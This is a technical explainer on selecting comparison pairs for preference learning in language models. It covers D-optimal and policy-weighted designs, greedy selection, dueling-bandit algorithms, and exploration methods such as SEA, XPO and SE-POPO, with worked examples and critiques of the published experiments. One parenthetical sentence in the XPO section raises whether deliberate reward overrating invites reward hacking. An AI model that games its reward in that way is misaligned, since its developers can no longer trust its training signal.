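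When three responses to one prompt each have their own reward and share no features, only differences in reward matter, so $k=2$. If all three are equally good, the D-optimal design splits the labels evenly among the three pairs, and each pair has $d_e=2$. If the rewards are 2, 0 and −2, the best response beats the worst 98% of the time, so comparing them adds almost no information. The D-optimal design then assigns half the labels to the best and middle responses, half to the middle and worst, and none to the best and worst. The omitted pair has $d_e=0.67$, well under the limit of 2.

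Choosing the wrong design moderately increases the number of labels needed in this example. With rewards of 2, 0 and −2, an even split needs about 30% more labels than the optimal design to reach the same determinant. If the responses are in fact equally good, leaving out one of the three pairs requires about 15% more labels than an even split.

Kahle and colleagues work out which designs can be optimal with more responses. A design for $m$ responses needs at least $m-1$ different pairs to connect them all. They prove that if a D-optimal design uses only that minimum, the pairs form a chain in which each response meets at most two others. For four or more responses, it is therefore never D-optimal to compare each one only with a single common baseline, convenient as that is. (This assumes a separate reward for every response. Shared features can change the answer.)

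Developers who don't know the rewards usually start with a pilot round, a small first set of labels. The pilot needn't determine the rewards exactly, because one design is usually optimal for a range of possible values. For example, with three responses whose rewards are evenly spaced, the chain is D-optimal whenever neighboring rewards differ by more than about 1.06. If the pilot labels indicate that a smaller gap is unlikely, the developer can commit to the chain.

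Another option is to use a plug-in estimate for each $p_e$, as Shen and colleagues do, but this estimate can be overconfident. In the example with length and humor, the current model was 90% sure about the humor pair despite having almost no information about humor. If the true probability is 50%, the label would add 0.25 instead of 0.09, so the plug-in estimate undervalues it by almost two thirds.

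A developer with a prior belief about the rewards can average the log-determinant over the values they consider plausible, so that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on a single estimate. A prior also helps when there are fewer labels than weights. With 1,000 labels and 4,096 weights, some directions get no information, so the determinant is zero for every list of pairs and can't be used to rank them. Shen and colleagues describe the standard fix, which is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, as in the Bayesian last layer.

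Many methods for language models leave out the factor $p_e(1-p_e)$, as the simplified Bayesian last layer does. The developer can then compute the determinant from the features alone, before collecting any answers.

### From shares to a list of pairs

Finding the best list directly is hopeless. There are about $10^{159}$ ways to choose 64 pairs from the 7,680 in a round with 64 prompts and sixteen responses to each. Greedy selection builds the list one pair at a time, always adding the pair that raises the determinant most. If $V$ is the information matrix so far, including any prior, then

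$$\det\!\big(V+p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top\big)=\det V\cdot\big(1+p(1-p)\,\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta\big).$$

Greedy selection therefore adds the pair with the largest $p(1-p)\,\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta$, which is the single-pair score $p(1-p)s^2$ from before. But like ActiveDPO, it updates $V$ after every choice without waiting for the label, since the information in a comparison doesn't depend on which response wins.

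This update keeps near-duplicates out of the batch. Suppose the information is 2.6 on length, 0.1 on humor and 0.15 on politeness. The pool contains fifty nearly identical pairs that would each add 0.09 on humor, and one pair that would add 0.09 on politeness. Scored separately, each humor pair multiplies the determinant by 1.9 and the politeness pair multiplies it by 1.6. A developer who takes the two highest scores therefore gets two humor pairs, which together multiply the determinant by 2.8. Greedy selection takes one humor pair, then updates the scores. A second humor pair would now multiply the determinant by only 1.5, so it takes the politeness pair instead, for a total factor of 3.0.

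Because of these diminishing returns, greedy selection is guaranteed to raise the log-determinant by at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest rise that any list of the same length could achieve. If the best list would multiply the determinant by 1,000, the greedy list multiplies it by at least about 79. This guarantee is loose and covers only the determinant, so the reward model can still be inaccurate if the features are poor.

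Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use greedy selection, without the factor $p(1-p)$, to choose which pairs of robot movements to compare. Their algorithm collects movements until the potential information has grown by a set factor, then selects a batch of queries. It can save labels because it stops adding queries once the determinant reaches the level that labeling every collected pair once would have given. They tested it on a simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a program answering the queries. Over ten runs, the version with greedy selection reached the highest reward and needed far fewer queries than the version that labeled every pair. The task is much simpler than judging text, and the program followed a known reward.

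Han and colleagues draw pairs at random from an optimized design. In that design, fifty identical pairs share the budget that a single copy would have received, so they don't crowd out other comparisons. A random draw may still include two copies of one pair and leave out a different pair, which matters most when few pairs are drawn.

### From rankings to reward models

Two papers from 2024 brought these ideas to preference data for language models. Mukherjee and colleagues introduced Dope, which chooses comparisons to learn an accurate ranking of items. Shen and colleagues say that it maximizes the determinant of the summed $\delta\delta^\top$ without using model predictions, and that its feedback was not limited to choices between two options. Scheid and colleagues applied optimal design to a linear reward model that takes the prompt into account. Han and colleagues say that this work aimed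 to minimize regret, the loss from choosing options worse than the best one.

Shen and colleagues (2025) then compared a range of selection rules on the same data. They used responses from three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B, to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing reward model provided the preference labels. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and applied each rule to a random 20,000 of them. They collected between 125 and 1,000 labels per round. They then retrained their own reward model, a small network that takes the language model's embeddings as input, and applied the linear formulas to its last layer.

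The evaluation used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, and measured how well the reward model ranked the responses and how good its top choice was. Two versions of D-optimality did best, one of which also counts the information from earlier rounds. Their results varied less across five runs than those of the alternatives, which included entropy, the largest predicted difference in reward, and a batch version of mutual information called BatchBALD. Both versions also beat the determinant without $p(1-p)$, the criterion closest to Dope. Since that criterion differs from D-optimality only in omitting this factor, the result suggests that the factor is worth estimating even with an imperfect model.

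D-optimality and mutual information measure almost the same thing. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant, so maximizing the determinant of the information matrix minimizes uncertainty about the weights. Shen and colleagues suggest that D-optimality was more stable than BatchBALD because it treats the earlier layers as fixed when choosing pairs and doesn't need a prior over them.

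Their method for building the list is cruder than greedy selection. They start from the information matrix for the entire pool and calculate, for each pair, how fast the determinant would fall if that pair's contribution shrank. They then take the pairs with the largest effect, or sample in proportion to it. A comparison with fifty near-copies in the pool scores low, because the other copies already cover it. But the score doesn't change once one copy is on the list, so redundant pairs can still enter a batch together. This might partly explain why their D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, although fresher estimates of $p$ would have the same effect.

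The study also found that allowing pairs of responses to different prompts usually helped. This may not hold for human annotators, because the study used a reward model as the annotator. If that model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, its scores for responses to different prompts would not be comparable.

### Choosing pairs for the final policy

D-optimality treats an error in one direction as no worse than the same proportional error in any other. But some errors in the reward barely affect what the trained model writes. Han and colleagues therefore ask which design gives the best policy after DPO training, measured by the standard objective, which they call $J$. Their result is that the quality of a design depends mainly on one number,

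$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^\star)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters of the best possible policy.

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes what the comparisons measure. In the simplest case, where the logarithm of the policy's probabilities is linear in the features up to a constant for each prompt, it is

$$\Sigma_D=\beta^2\sum_e w_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top,$$

which is the information matrix without the factor $p_e(1-p_e)$. The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions that comparisons can measure. A large entry in $\Sigma_D^\dagger$ means that the labels will leave a large error in that direction.

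The matrix $I(\theta^\star)$, the Fisher information of the policy itself, describes how much such errors matter. In the simplest case, it is the covariance of the features across the best policy's responses, averaged over prompts. If those responses differ a lot in length but hardly at all in humor, an error about length shifts more probabilities than an error about humor. The criterion is therefore a version of A-optimality that weights each variance by its effect on the policy.

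Suppose the policy's responses have a variance of 0.16 in length and 0.01 in humor, and a label adds the same amount of information whether it is used for length or humor. D-optimality and ordinary A-optimality both split the labels evenly. Up to a constant, the trace weighted by these variances is then $0.16/0.5+0.01/0.5=0.34$. To minimize it, the developer should make each share proportional to the square root of the variance, which puts 80% of the labels on length and 20% on humor. The weighted trace falls to $0.16/0.8+0.01/0.2=0.25$, so the developer needs about a quarter fewer labels to reach the same value. This weighting also puts few labels on anything the policy rarely does, however serious it would be.

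### The bounds and where they come from

Han and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the gap between the best policy $\pi^\star$ and the trained policy $\hat\pi_n$. With high probability and a large enough number of labels $n$, DPO achieves

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi_n)\le\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^\star)\Sigma_D^\dagger\big).$$

In the other direction, no method of learning a policy of this kind from the same answers can have an average gap below

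$$\frac{\beta}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^\star)\Sigma_D^\dagger\big)\big],$$

where the average covers a prior distribution over the possible $\theta^\star$. According to both bounds, halving the trace is worth as much as doubling the number of labels.

The proof starts from an exact identity. As in the derivation of DPO, one writes the reward in terms of the best policy, and then substitutes it into the objective. What remains is

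$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The gap is thus $\beta$ times the average divergence from the best policy. For a small parameter error $\Delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top I(\theta^\star)\Delta$, so the gap depends on the policy's Fisher information $I(\theta^\star)$.

The proof next bounds the size of $\Delta$. In the simplest case, DPO is a logistic regression on feature differences. The variance of each answer is at most ¼, and the Hessian of the loss is at least a constant times $\Sigma_D$, so the covariance of the error is at most of order $\Sigma_D^\dagger/n$. Averaging $\Delta^\top I(\theta^\star)\Delta$ over errors with that covariance gives the trace. For more complex policies, the loss may have several local minima, so the proof first shows that with enough labels the DPO estimate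 is close to $\theta^\star$, where the same argument works.

Han and colleagues derive the lower bound from the van Trees inequality, which limits how accurate any estimate can be given the information in the data and the prior. Each answer contributes at most $\tfrac14\Sigma_D$ of information on average, so $n$ answers contribute at most $\tfrac n4\Sigma_D$. In a complex model, very different parameters can produce nearly the same policy, so for such models Han and colleagues measure error as a distance between policies rather than parameters.

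Han and colleagues call the bounds matching, but the two can differ by a very large factor, because the constant $C$ grows in proportion to the number of directions that comparisons can measure, which may be in the thousands. This factor probably comes from the proof technique, since standard large-sample theory for logistic regression doesn't produce it. Still, the theorem doesn't establish which of two designs is better if their traces differ by a factor smaller than the ratio between the bounds.

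Omitting the factor $p_e(1-p_e)$ adds to this slack. The proof absorbs the discrepancy into a constant, but if many pairs in the pool have predictable answers, the criterion may request labels for them that a design with the factor would avoid.

The criterion also has a local-optimality problem because it depends on $\theta^\star$, which is unknown. Han and colleagues substitute $\theta_0$, the parameters of the reference policy, and prove that the resulting design is nearly as good as the ideal one if the reference policy is close enough to the policy with parameters $\theta^\star$. That assumption is reasonable when $\beta$ is large and training changes the policy little, but less so when preferences are being collected because the reference policy behaves badly.

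### How the policy-based design performs

The simulations support the criterion when its assumptions hold. Designs based on $\theta_0$ did almost as well as designs based on the true $\theta^\star$. The 4 to 44% advantage over Dope comes from a test with twelve features, five randomly generated problems and twenty repetitions of each. In the same test, the remaining gap to the best policy was 58 to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO, the gradient-based method. But Han and colleagues ran ActiveDPO in a single batch, although it was designed to update the policy between batches. The result shows that ActiveDPO is a poor way to choose a whole list in advance, but leaves open how the two methods would compare if ActiveDPO could use answers from earlier batches.

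In their first test on real language models, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to write positive movie reviews in the style of IMDb. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the pairs to label. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. For comparison, they used the first 175 prompts in the first version and the first two responses to each prompt in the second, which amounts to choosing at random. Over 30 runs of the first version and 80 of the second, models trained on the designed datasets wrote more positive reviews for the same divergence from the starting model.

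The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B, another small open model, and 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The designed datasets contained 80,400 or 96,480 of these pairs (50% or 60%), and the comparison datasets contained the same number from the start of the data. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' responses against those the original annotators had preferred. The models trained on designed datasets won more often at both budgets and at all three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is).

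This is weaker evidence for saving labels than it looks. Each prompt came with one ready-made pair, so the design chose only prompts, not which responses to compare. The start of a dataset is also not a random sample if its makers grouped similar conversations. At the larger budget, two lists drawn independently would share about 60% of their pairs, which leaves limited room for a difference. Each win rate rests on 500 prompts, so its standard error is about two percentage points. The starting model had also already trained on the preferred response from every pair in the training data, so the experiment had used the labels for the whole pool before the design chose any pairs.

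Neither language-model experiment included Dope or any other design method. The evidence that one should design for the policy, rather than for accurate weights or rankings, therefore comes from simulations in which the theory's assumptions were largely true.

### Which assumptions language models break

The theory assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best policy exactly. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may hold only approximately for large language models, but some of these conditions fail by a wide margin.

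One condition requires that, for every direction comparisons can measure, each prompt's pool contain two responses that clearly differ in that direction. Sixteen responses have at most fifteen independent differences, so a pool of that size can't satisfy the condition if there are thousands of such directions. The proof seems to need the condition only on average over prompts, which is far more plausible. A large, varied set of prompts may then cover the directions that each prompt's pool misses.

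The small number of labels is a more serious problem. The upper bound applies only above a minimum $n$ that grows with the number of parameters in the policy, and DPO changed every parameter of GPT-2-large in the IMDb experiment. Even the features outnumber the labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GPT-2-large represents a response with 1,280 numbers, and 175 comparisons can measure at most 175 directions among them. Han and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix so they can still compute an inverse, which makes the design depend partly on an arbitrary constant.

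The features are also a substitute for those in the theory, which uses the gradient of the policy's implicit reward with respect to all its parameters. The experiments use the model's internal representation of the last token. For Pythia, Han and colleagues compressed this to 128 numbers before computing the design, which can hide important differences, as a frozen backbone can. The IMDb results suggest that the method can still work under these conditions, but as a heuristic for finding varied and relevant comparisons, without the guarantee.

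## How should pairs be chosen one after another as answers arrive?

If the first twenty answers show that one response in a pool is hopeless, a list of pairs drawn up in advance may still contain thirty more comparisons with it. A developer who chooses one pair at a time can drop that response at once. But they first have to decide whether showing someone two poor responses does any harm, because an algorithm designed to avoid this picks very different pairs from one designed only to learn.

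The problem comes from search engines. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, considered an engine that could rank its results in many different ways. Users rarely rate a ranking, but the engine can mix two rankings on one page and infer from the clicks which one the user prefers. Every such test reaches a real user, so the engine should find a good ranking method without showing many bad results along the way. Yue and Joachims named this the dueling bandit problem. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing. An ordinary bandit, unlike a duel, returns a number.)

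Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that option $i$ beats option $j$, and let option 1 be the best. A common definition of the regret from comparing $i$ with $j$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(p_{1i}-\tfrac12\right)+\left(p_{1j}-\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

the average advantage of the best option over the two on display. Suppose response A beats B 70% of the time and C 80% of the time. Comparing A with B then costs 0.10, and comparing B with C costs 0.25. The learner tries to keep the total over all rounds low.

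### Four definitions of the best response

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response more than half the time, so it is clearly the best. Without that assumption, there may be no such response. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent.

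Suppose annotators compare three wedding toasts. Forty percent rank the funny toast first, the short one second and the sentimental one last. Another 35% rank them short, sentimental, funny, and the remaining 25% rank them sentimental, funny, short. The funny toast beats the short one in 65% of comparisons, the short one beats the sentimental one in 75%, and the sentimental one beats the funny one in 60%.

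| Winner | Definition | Among the toasts |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | beats every other response more than half the time | none |
| Copeland | beats the largest number of other responses | three-way tie |
| Borda | has the highest average chance of beating the others | short, with 55% |
| von Neumann | a lottery over responses that wins at least half the time against any response | funny 50%, short 20%, sentimental 30% |

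The von Neumann winner always exists. Dudík and colleagues prove this by treating the comparison as a game in which two players each pick a response, and the one whose response is preferred wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a random strategy that at least breaks even on average. In this example, the short toast is the Borda winner but has the smallest share of the lottery.

Duplicates can change the Borda and Copeland winners. If the pool contains a second copy of the short toast, the funny toast's average rises to 57% and the short toast's falls to 53%. The funny toast also becomes the sole Copeland winner, since it now beats two responses. This is a problem for language models because they often produce near-copies. In the lottery, the copies split the short toast's 20%.

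The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ even without a cycle. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average win rate is 70% and A's is 55%. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) favors A in such cases because users prefer it in a direct comparison. It also notes that finding the Borda winner needs no special method, since one can compare each option with random opponents and treat a win as an ordinary reward.

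Real preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry in milder ways. *Beat the Mean Bandit* gives results for six ranking methods on a search engine for research papers. One method beat all the others. Among the other five, there were three methods, A, B and C, where A beat B 54% of the time and B beat C 54% of the time, but A beat C only 51% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat C at least 54% of the time. Margins this small may be partly noise.

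### A confidence-bound algorithm

The relative upper confidence bound algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. For each pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that $i$ beats $j$,

$$u_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}}+\sqrt{\frac{0.51\ln t}{n_{ij}}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times they have met, and $t$ is the current round. (Any constant above 0.5 will do in place of 0.51.) The square root shrinks as the two responses meet more often and grows slowly while they don't meet. Each round has three steps:

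1. Find every response whose optimistic estimate is at least ½ against all others. Any of them could still be the best, so pick one at random as the champion.
2. As its opponent, pick the response with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion is itself eligible, with a chance of exactly ½.
3. Show the pair and record the winner.

Suppose that after 90 answers, A has won 28 of 40 comparisons with B and 24 of 30 with C, and B has won 11 of 20 with C. The optimistic estimate of the chance of beating A is 0.54 for B and 0.48 for C. Because C's estimate is below ½, C can no longer be the champion, and the algorithm compares A with B whichever of them it picks as champion. If A wins eight of the next ten, B's estimate drops to just under 0.50. A is then the only possible champion, and no rival's optimistic estimate against it exceeds ½, so the algorithm compares A with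 itself.

It keeps doing this for 15 rounds. Around round 116, the growth of $\ln t$ raises B's estimate back to ½, and the algorithm tests B again. These checks become rarer because $\ln t$ grows ever more slowly.

### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces optimism with random draws. The learner draws one plausible version of the world and acts as if it were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) does this twice per round, once to choose each response. If $i$ has beaten $j$ in $w_{ij}$ comparisons and lost to $j$ in $w_{ji}$, the learner's belief about $p_{ij}$ is a beta distribution with parameters $w_{ij}+1$ and $w_{ji}+1$.

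To choose the first response, the algorithm uses confidence bounds to rule out unlikely winners. It then draws a win probability for every pair and picks the remaining response that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the second, it draws a new probability that each response beats the first, again setting the first response's probability against itself to ½, and picks the response with the highest probability. It skips any response that already beats the first with high confidence, since comparing them again would add little information.

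As answers accumulate, the draws shift from exploring to exploiting without a set schedule. A draw puts B ahead of A 34% of the time if A has won three of their five comparisons, but only 0.6% of the time if A has won 28 of 40. With the 90 answers above, the confidence-bound algorithm would still test B, while Double Thompson Sampling would compare A with itself in about 99% of rounds.

Wu and Liu show why the algorithm also needs confidence bounds. Suppose one response beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, and the runner-up loses narrowly to it but beats all the rest every time. In random draws, the true winner will often lose to several of the others, so the runner-up appears to beat more responses. Without the bounds, the algorithm could keep choosing the runner-up first for a long time.

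### Picking the widest interval

Pure exploration ignores how good the displayed responses are. Its simplest rule picks the pair whose win probability has the widest confidence interval. In the example, that pair is B and C, which have been compared only 20 times, although both probably lose to A. Comparing them again helps to rank all three responses or train an accurate reward model, but it does little to identify the best response.

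MaxInP, which Aadirupa Saha introduced in 2021, removes every response that another one almost certainly beats, then compares the remaining pair with the widest interval. After removing C, it compares A with B. In a linear reward model, the interval's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta}$, so the second step is close to ActiveDPO's rule.

### What the guarantees promise

For a fixed set of $K$ options, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. In the table, $\Delta_i$ is the best option's chance of beating option $i$, minus ½.

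| Method | Main assumption | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | a full ranking with consistent margins | $K\log T/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Relative upper confidence bound | a Condorcet winner | $K^2\log T$, later improved to $K\log T$ |
| Double Thompson Sampling | no two options exactly tied | $K^2\log T$ |
| Two competing bandits | a Condorcet winner | $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ |

Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced Interleaved Filter in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. The algorithm compares one candidate with all its rivals in turn, drops the clear losers, and switches to any rival that clearly beats the candidate. It requires $T$ in advance. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives the improved bound for the confidence-bound algorithm and a lower bound of order $K\log T$, which no algorithm can beat in general. Wu and Liu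 improve their own bound to $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$ when there is a Condorcet winner.

In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) were the first to match the lower bound in both $K$ and the gaps $\Delta_i$ for any set of options with a Condorcet winner. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options and is rewarded when that option wins. Because each copy faces an opponent that keeps adapting, the algorithm must also work against an adversary.

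Sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to name the best option with a given confidence, grows faster than regret as the gaps shrink. Distinguishing a 60% chance of winning from a coin flip takes on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms, and distinguishing 51% takes 10,000. Each comparison between the best option and its rival adds half the gap to the regret, so the closer rival requires 100 times as many comparisons but causes only 10 times as much regret. Near-ties are therefore much less of a problem when the goal is low regret than when it is to name the best option.

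These results all assume that preferences don't change and that the same options are compared repeatedly. But a developer usually buys only one label per prompt. We can therefore infer little about language models from the orders above unless answers to one prompt also provide information about others.

### When a comparison that teaches nothing is the right choice

Comparing A with itself has no regret, but the answer contains no information. The feature difference $\delta$ is zero and every reward model predicts ½, so the Fisher information and the mutual information are both zero. The example with A, B and C shows this conflict between keeping regret low and gaining information. Weak regret, which Yue and colleagues also define, counts only the better of the responses shown.

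| Pair | Regret | Weak regret | What the answer helps settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0 | whether B is better than A |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.20 | whether C is better than B |

Over 1,000 rounds, comparing A with itself has a total regret of 0, and comparing B with C has a total regret of 250. For a search engine that has found its best ranking method, comparing A with itself is correct because it amounts to ending the experiment and giving users the best results. But a developer who pays annotators $1.30 per label would spend $1,300 on 1,000 comparisons of A with itself and learn nothing.

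Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to language models in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. When ChatGPT asks users to choose between two responses, both should be good because the users came for help, so regret is the right measure. Paid annotators lose nothing by reading a bad response, so with them the aim is to train a good policy with as few labels as possible.

The aims of finding the best option and minimizing regret overlap if the number of rounds is known. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), explains that most regret algorithms first identify the best option and then show only that one. Regret is at most 1 per round, so a limit on the number of comparisons in the first phase also limits that phase's total regret. But Yue and colleagues warn that the most efficient methods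 for finding the best option do badly on regret, because they make too many comparisons involving options far from the best.

Liu and colleagues tested the distinction on summaries of Reddit posts, with an existing reward model as the annotator. Drawing both responses by Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, meaning it showed the best responses during training, and picking the most uncertain pair showed the worst. The best trained policy came from drawing one response by Thompson sampling and choosing the opponent whose chance of winning was most uncertain. Picking the most uncertain pair produced the second-best policy, and drawing both responses by Thompson sampling produced the worst. A regret-minimizing algorithm may therefore be the wrong choice for a developer who pays annotators and mainly wants a good trained policy.

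### Prompts as contexts

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before choosing two options to compare. Dudík and colleagues define the best policy as a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of policies that, averaged over prompts, wins at least half the time against any single policy.

There are far too many policies to treat each one as an option in an ordinary dueling bandit. Choosing one of sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts allows about $10^{77}$ policies, and the regret of the older algorithms grows at least in proportion to the number of options. Dudík and colleagues give algorithms for which the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies (about 177 here). Two of these algorithms also avoid listing the policies, provided that another program can find the best policy for any given set of losses.

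A linear reward model shares information between prompts more directly, because comparing two tax answers and comparing two poems can both show how much annotators value brevity. With $d$ features, MaxInP's regret is of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The number of responses does not appear in this bound.

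The developer can also choose the prompt. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) estimate each response's Borda score, its chance of beating a random response to the same prompt. For each prompt, they take the highest upper bound on any response's score, subtract the highest lower bound, and choose the prompt with the largest difference. If these bounds are 0.65 and 0.60 for a tax question and 0.85 and 0.40 for a question about drug interactions, they choose the drug question. The annotator then compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random one.

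For linear rewards, the resulting policy's shortfall on its worst prompt is of order $d\log T/\sqrt T$. This is stronger than a guarantee about the average prompt, because a policy can do well on average and still fail on a rare prompt. But the proof assumes that opponents are drawn uniformly from all responses, and a uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish that loses to any sensible answer. The language-model version therefore uses DPO and estimates uncertainty with dropout, and the proof does not cover it.

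### Response sets too large to list

A language model can produce more responses than any algorithm could score, so Liu and colleagues' system, SEA, searches only a pool of responses from the current policy. It keeps an ensemble of reward heads, picks one at random, and takes the response that this head scores highest. To choose the second response for live users, it picks further heads at random until one scores a different response highest. For paid annotators, it chooses the response whose predicted chance of beating the first varies most across the heads.

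With models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA reached the same win rates with a half to a fifth as many queries as a method that drew both responses from the current policy. The choice of pairs explains only part of this gain, because SEA also trains the policy on extra pairs that its reward heads label without further queries.

Another approach changes the policy so that it generates unfamiliar responses. XPO, SELM and VPO, three methods from 2024, add an optimistic bonus to the training objective. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe them, they all choose the next reward function by a rule of the form

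$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_r\left\{-\ell(r,\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\right\}.$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the answers so far. The second is a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, equal to the highest value of the standard objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward.

Suppose one reward function has a log-likelihood of −100 and allows a value of 2, and another has a log-likelihood of −101 and allows a value of 5. With $\alpha=0.5$, the totals are −99 and −98.5, so the rule selects the second, although it fits the answers slightly worse. The second function presumably gives high rewards to responses that nobody has compared, and the policy now starts to produce them. If annotators dislike them, the log-likelihood of that function falls and the rule abandons it. (Whether this deliberate overrating invites reward hacking is a separate question.)

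Like DPO, XPO rewrites the objective in terms of the policy alone, so it needs no separate reward model or ensemble and takes little computation. In this form, its bonus lowers the probability of responses the model already tends to give, which leaves more probability for others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, XPO improved only slightly on ordinary sampling with the smallest model and did worse than ordinary sampling with the larger ones.

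### Why lopsided answers weaken the guarantees

The number of labels required by the guarantees for these optimistic methods grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, because the logistic curve is nearly flat when two rewards are far apart. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 11, and the annotator compares each with a weak response whose reward is 0. The weak response beats the first about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 60,000, so tens of thousands of labels might not show which good response is better. If the annotator compares the two good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are usually enough.

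The older proofs bound the error in the predicted choice probabilities, then convert it into an error in the rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities, which is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. The same error in probability can therefore correspond to a reward error about 5,500 times larger in the second case. Chen and colleagues argue that this weakness affects the algorithms as well as the proofs. Several methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better, it wins nearly every comparison, and the answers provide little information about how to improve it further.

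The SE-POPO algorithm changes both the opponent and the bonus. Within each training interval, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed sampler. The policies trained during that interval then become the next sampler. The bonus increases with the predicted chance of beating the sampler, whereas in the older methods it increases with the predicted reward. Once a response's predicted chance of winning is 99%, raising its predicted reward further adds almost nothing to the bonus.

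The sampler therefore climbs in steps. If an interval produces a policy that beats the sampler 90% of the time, that policy is about 2.2 reward units better. Five such steps cover a difference of 11, and no step requires anyone to measure a very lopsided probability. The proof guarantees a smaller gain per interval and uses about $R_{\max}$ intervals. Once the sampler is nearly as good as the policy, an error in the choice probability corresponds to a reward error at most $20R_{\max}$ times as large. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, SE-POPO needs a number of labels of order

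$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring the remaining logarithmic factors.

The new bound still grows steeply, as the seventh power of $R_{\max}$. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than the older bounds only when $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 21 if they grow as $e^{R_{\max}}$, or about 7 if they grow as $e^{2R_{\max}}$. The theorem answers an open question about whether exponential growth is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that SE-POPO needs fewer labels at ordinary reward ranges. It also assumes that choice probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features (an appendix relaxes this), and that the penalty $\beta$ shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

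In the experiments, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator.

| Measure after three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same annotator | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same annotator | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
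| Average length of response | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO came first on all three quality measures, but on held-out prompts it led DPO by less than one percentage point. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge. Chen and colleagues give such benchmarks little weight, because in practice the same kind of annotator would both train and evaluate the model. The version they tested omits half of the new bonus, because computing that half requires fresh responses at every training step.

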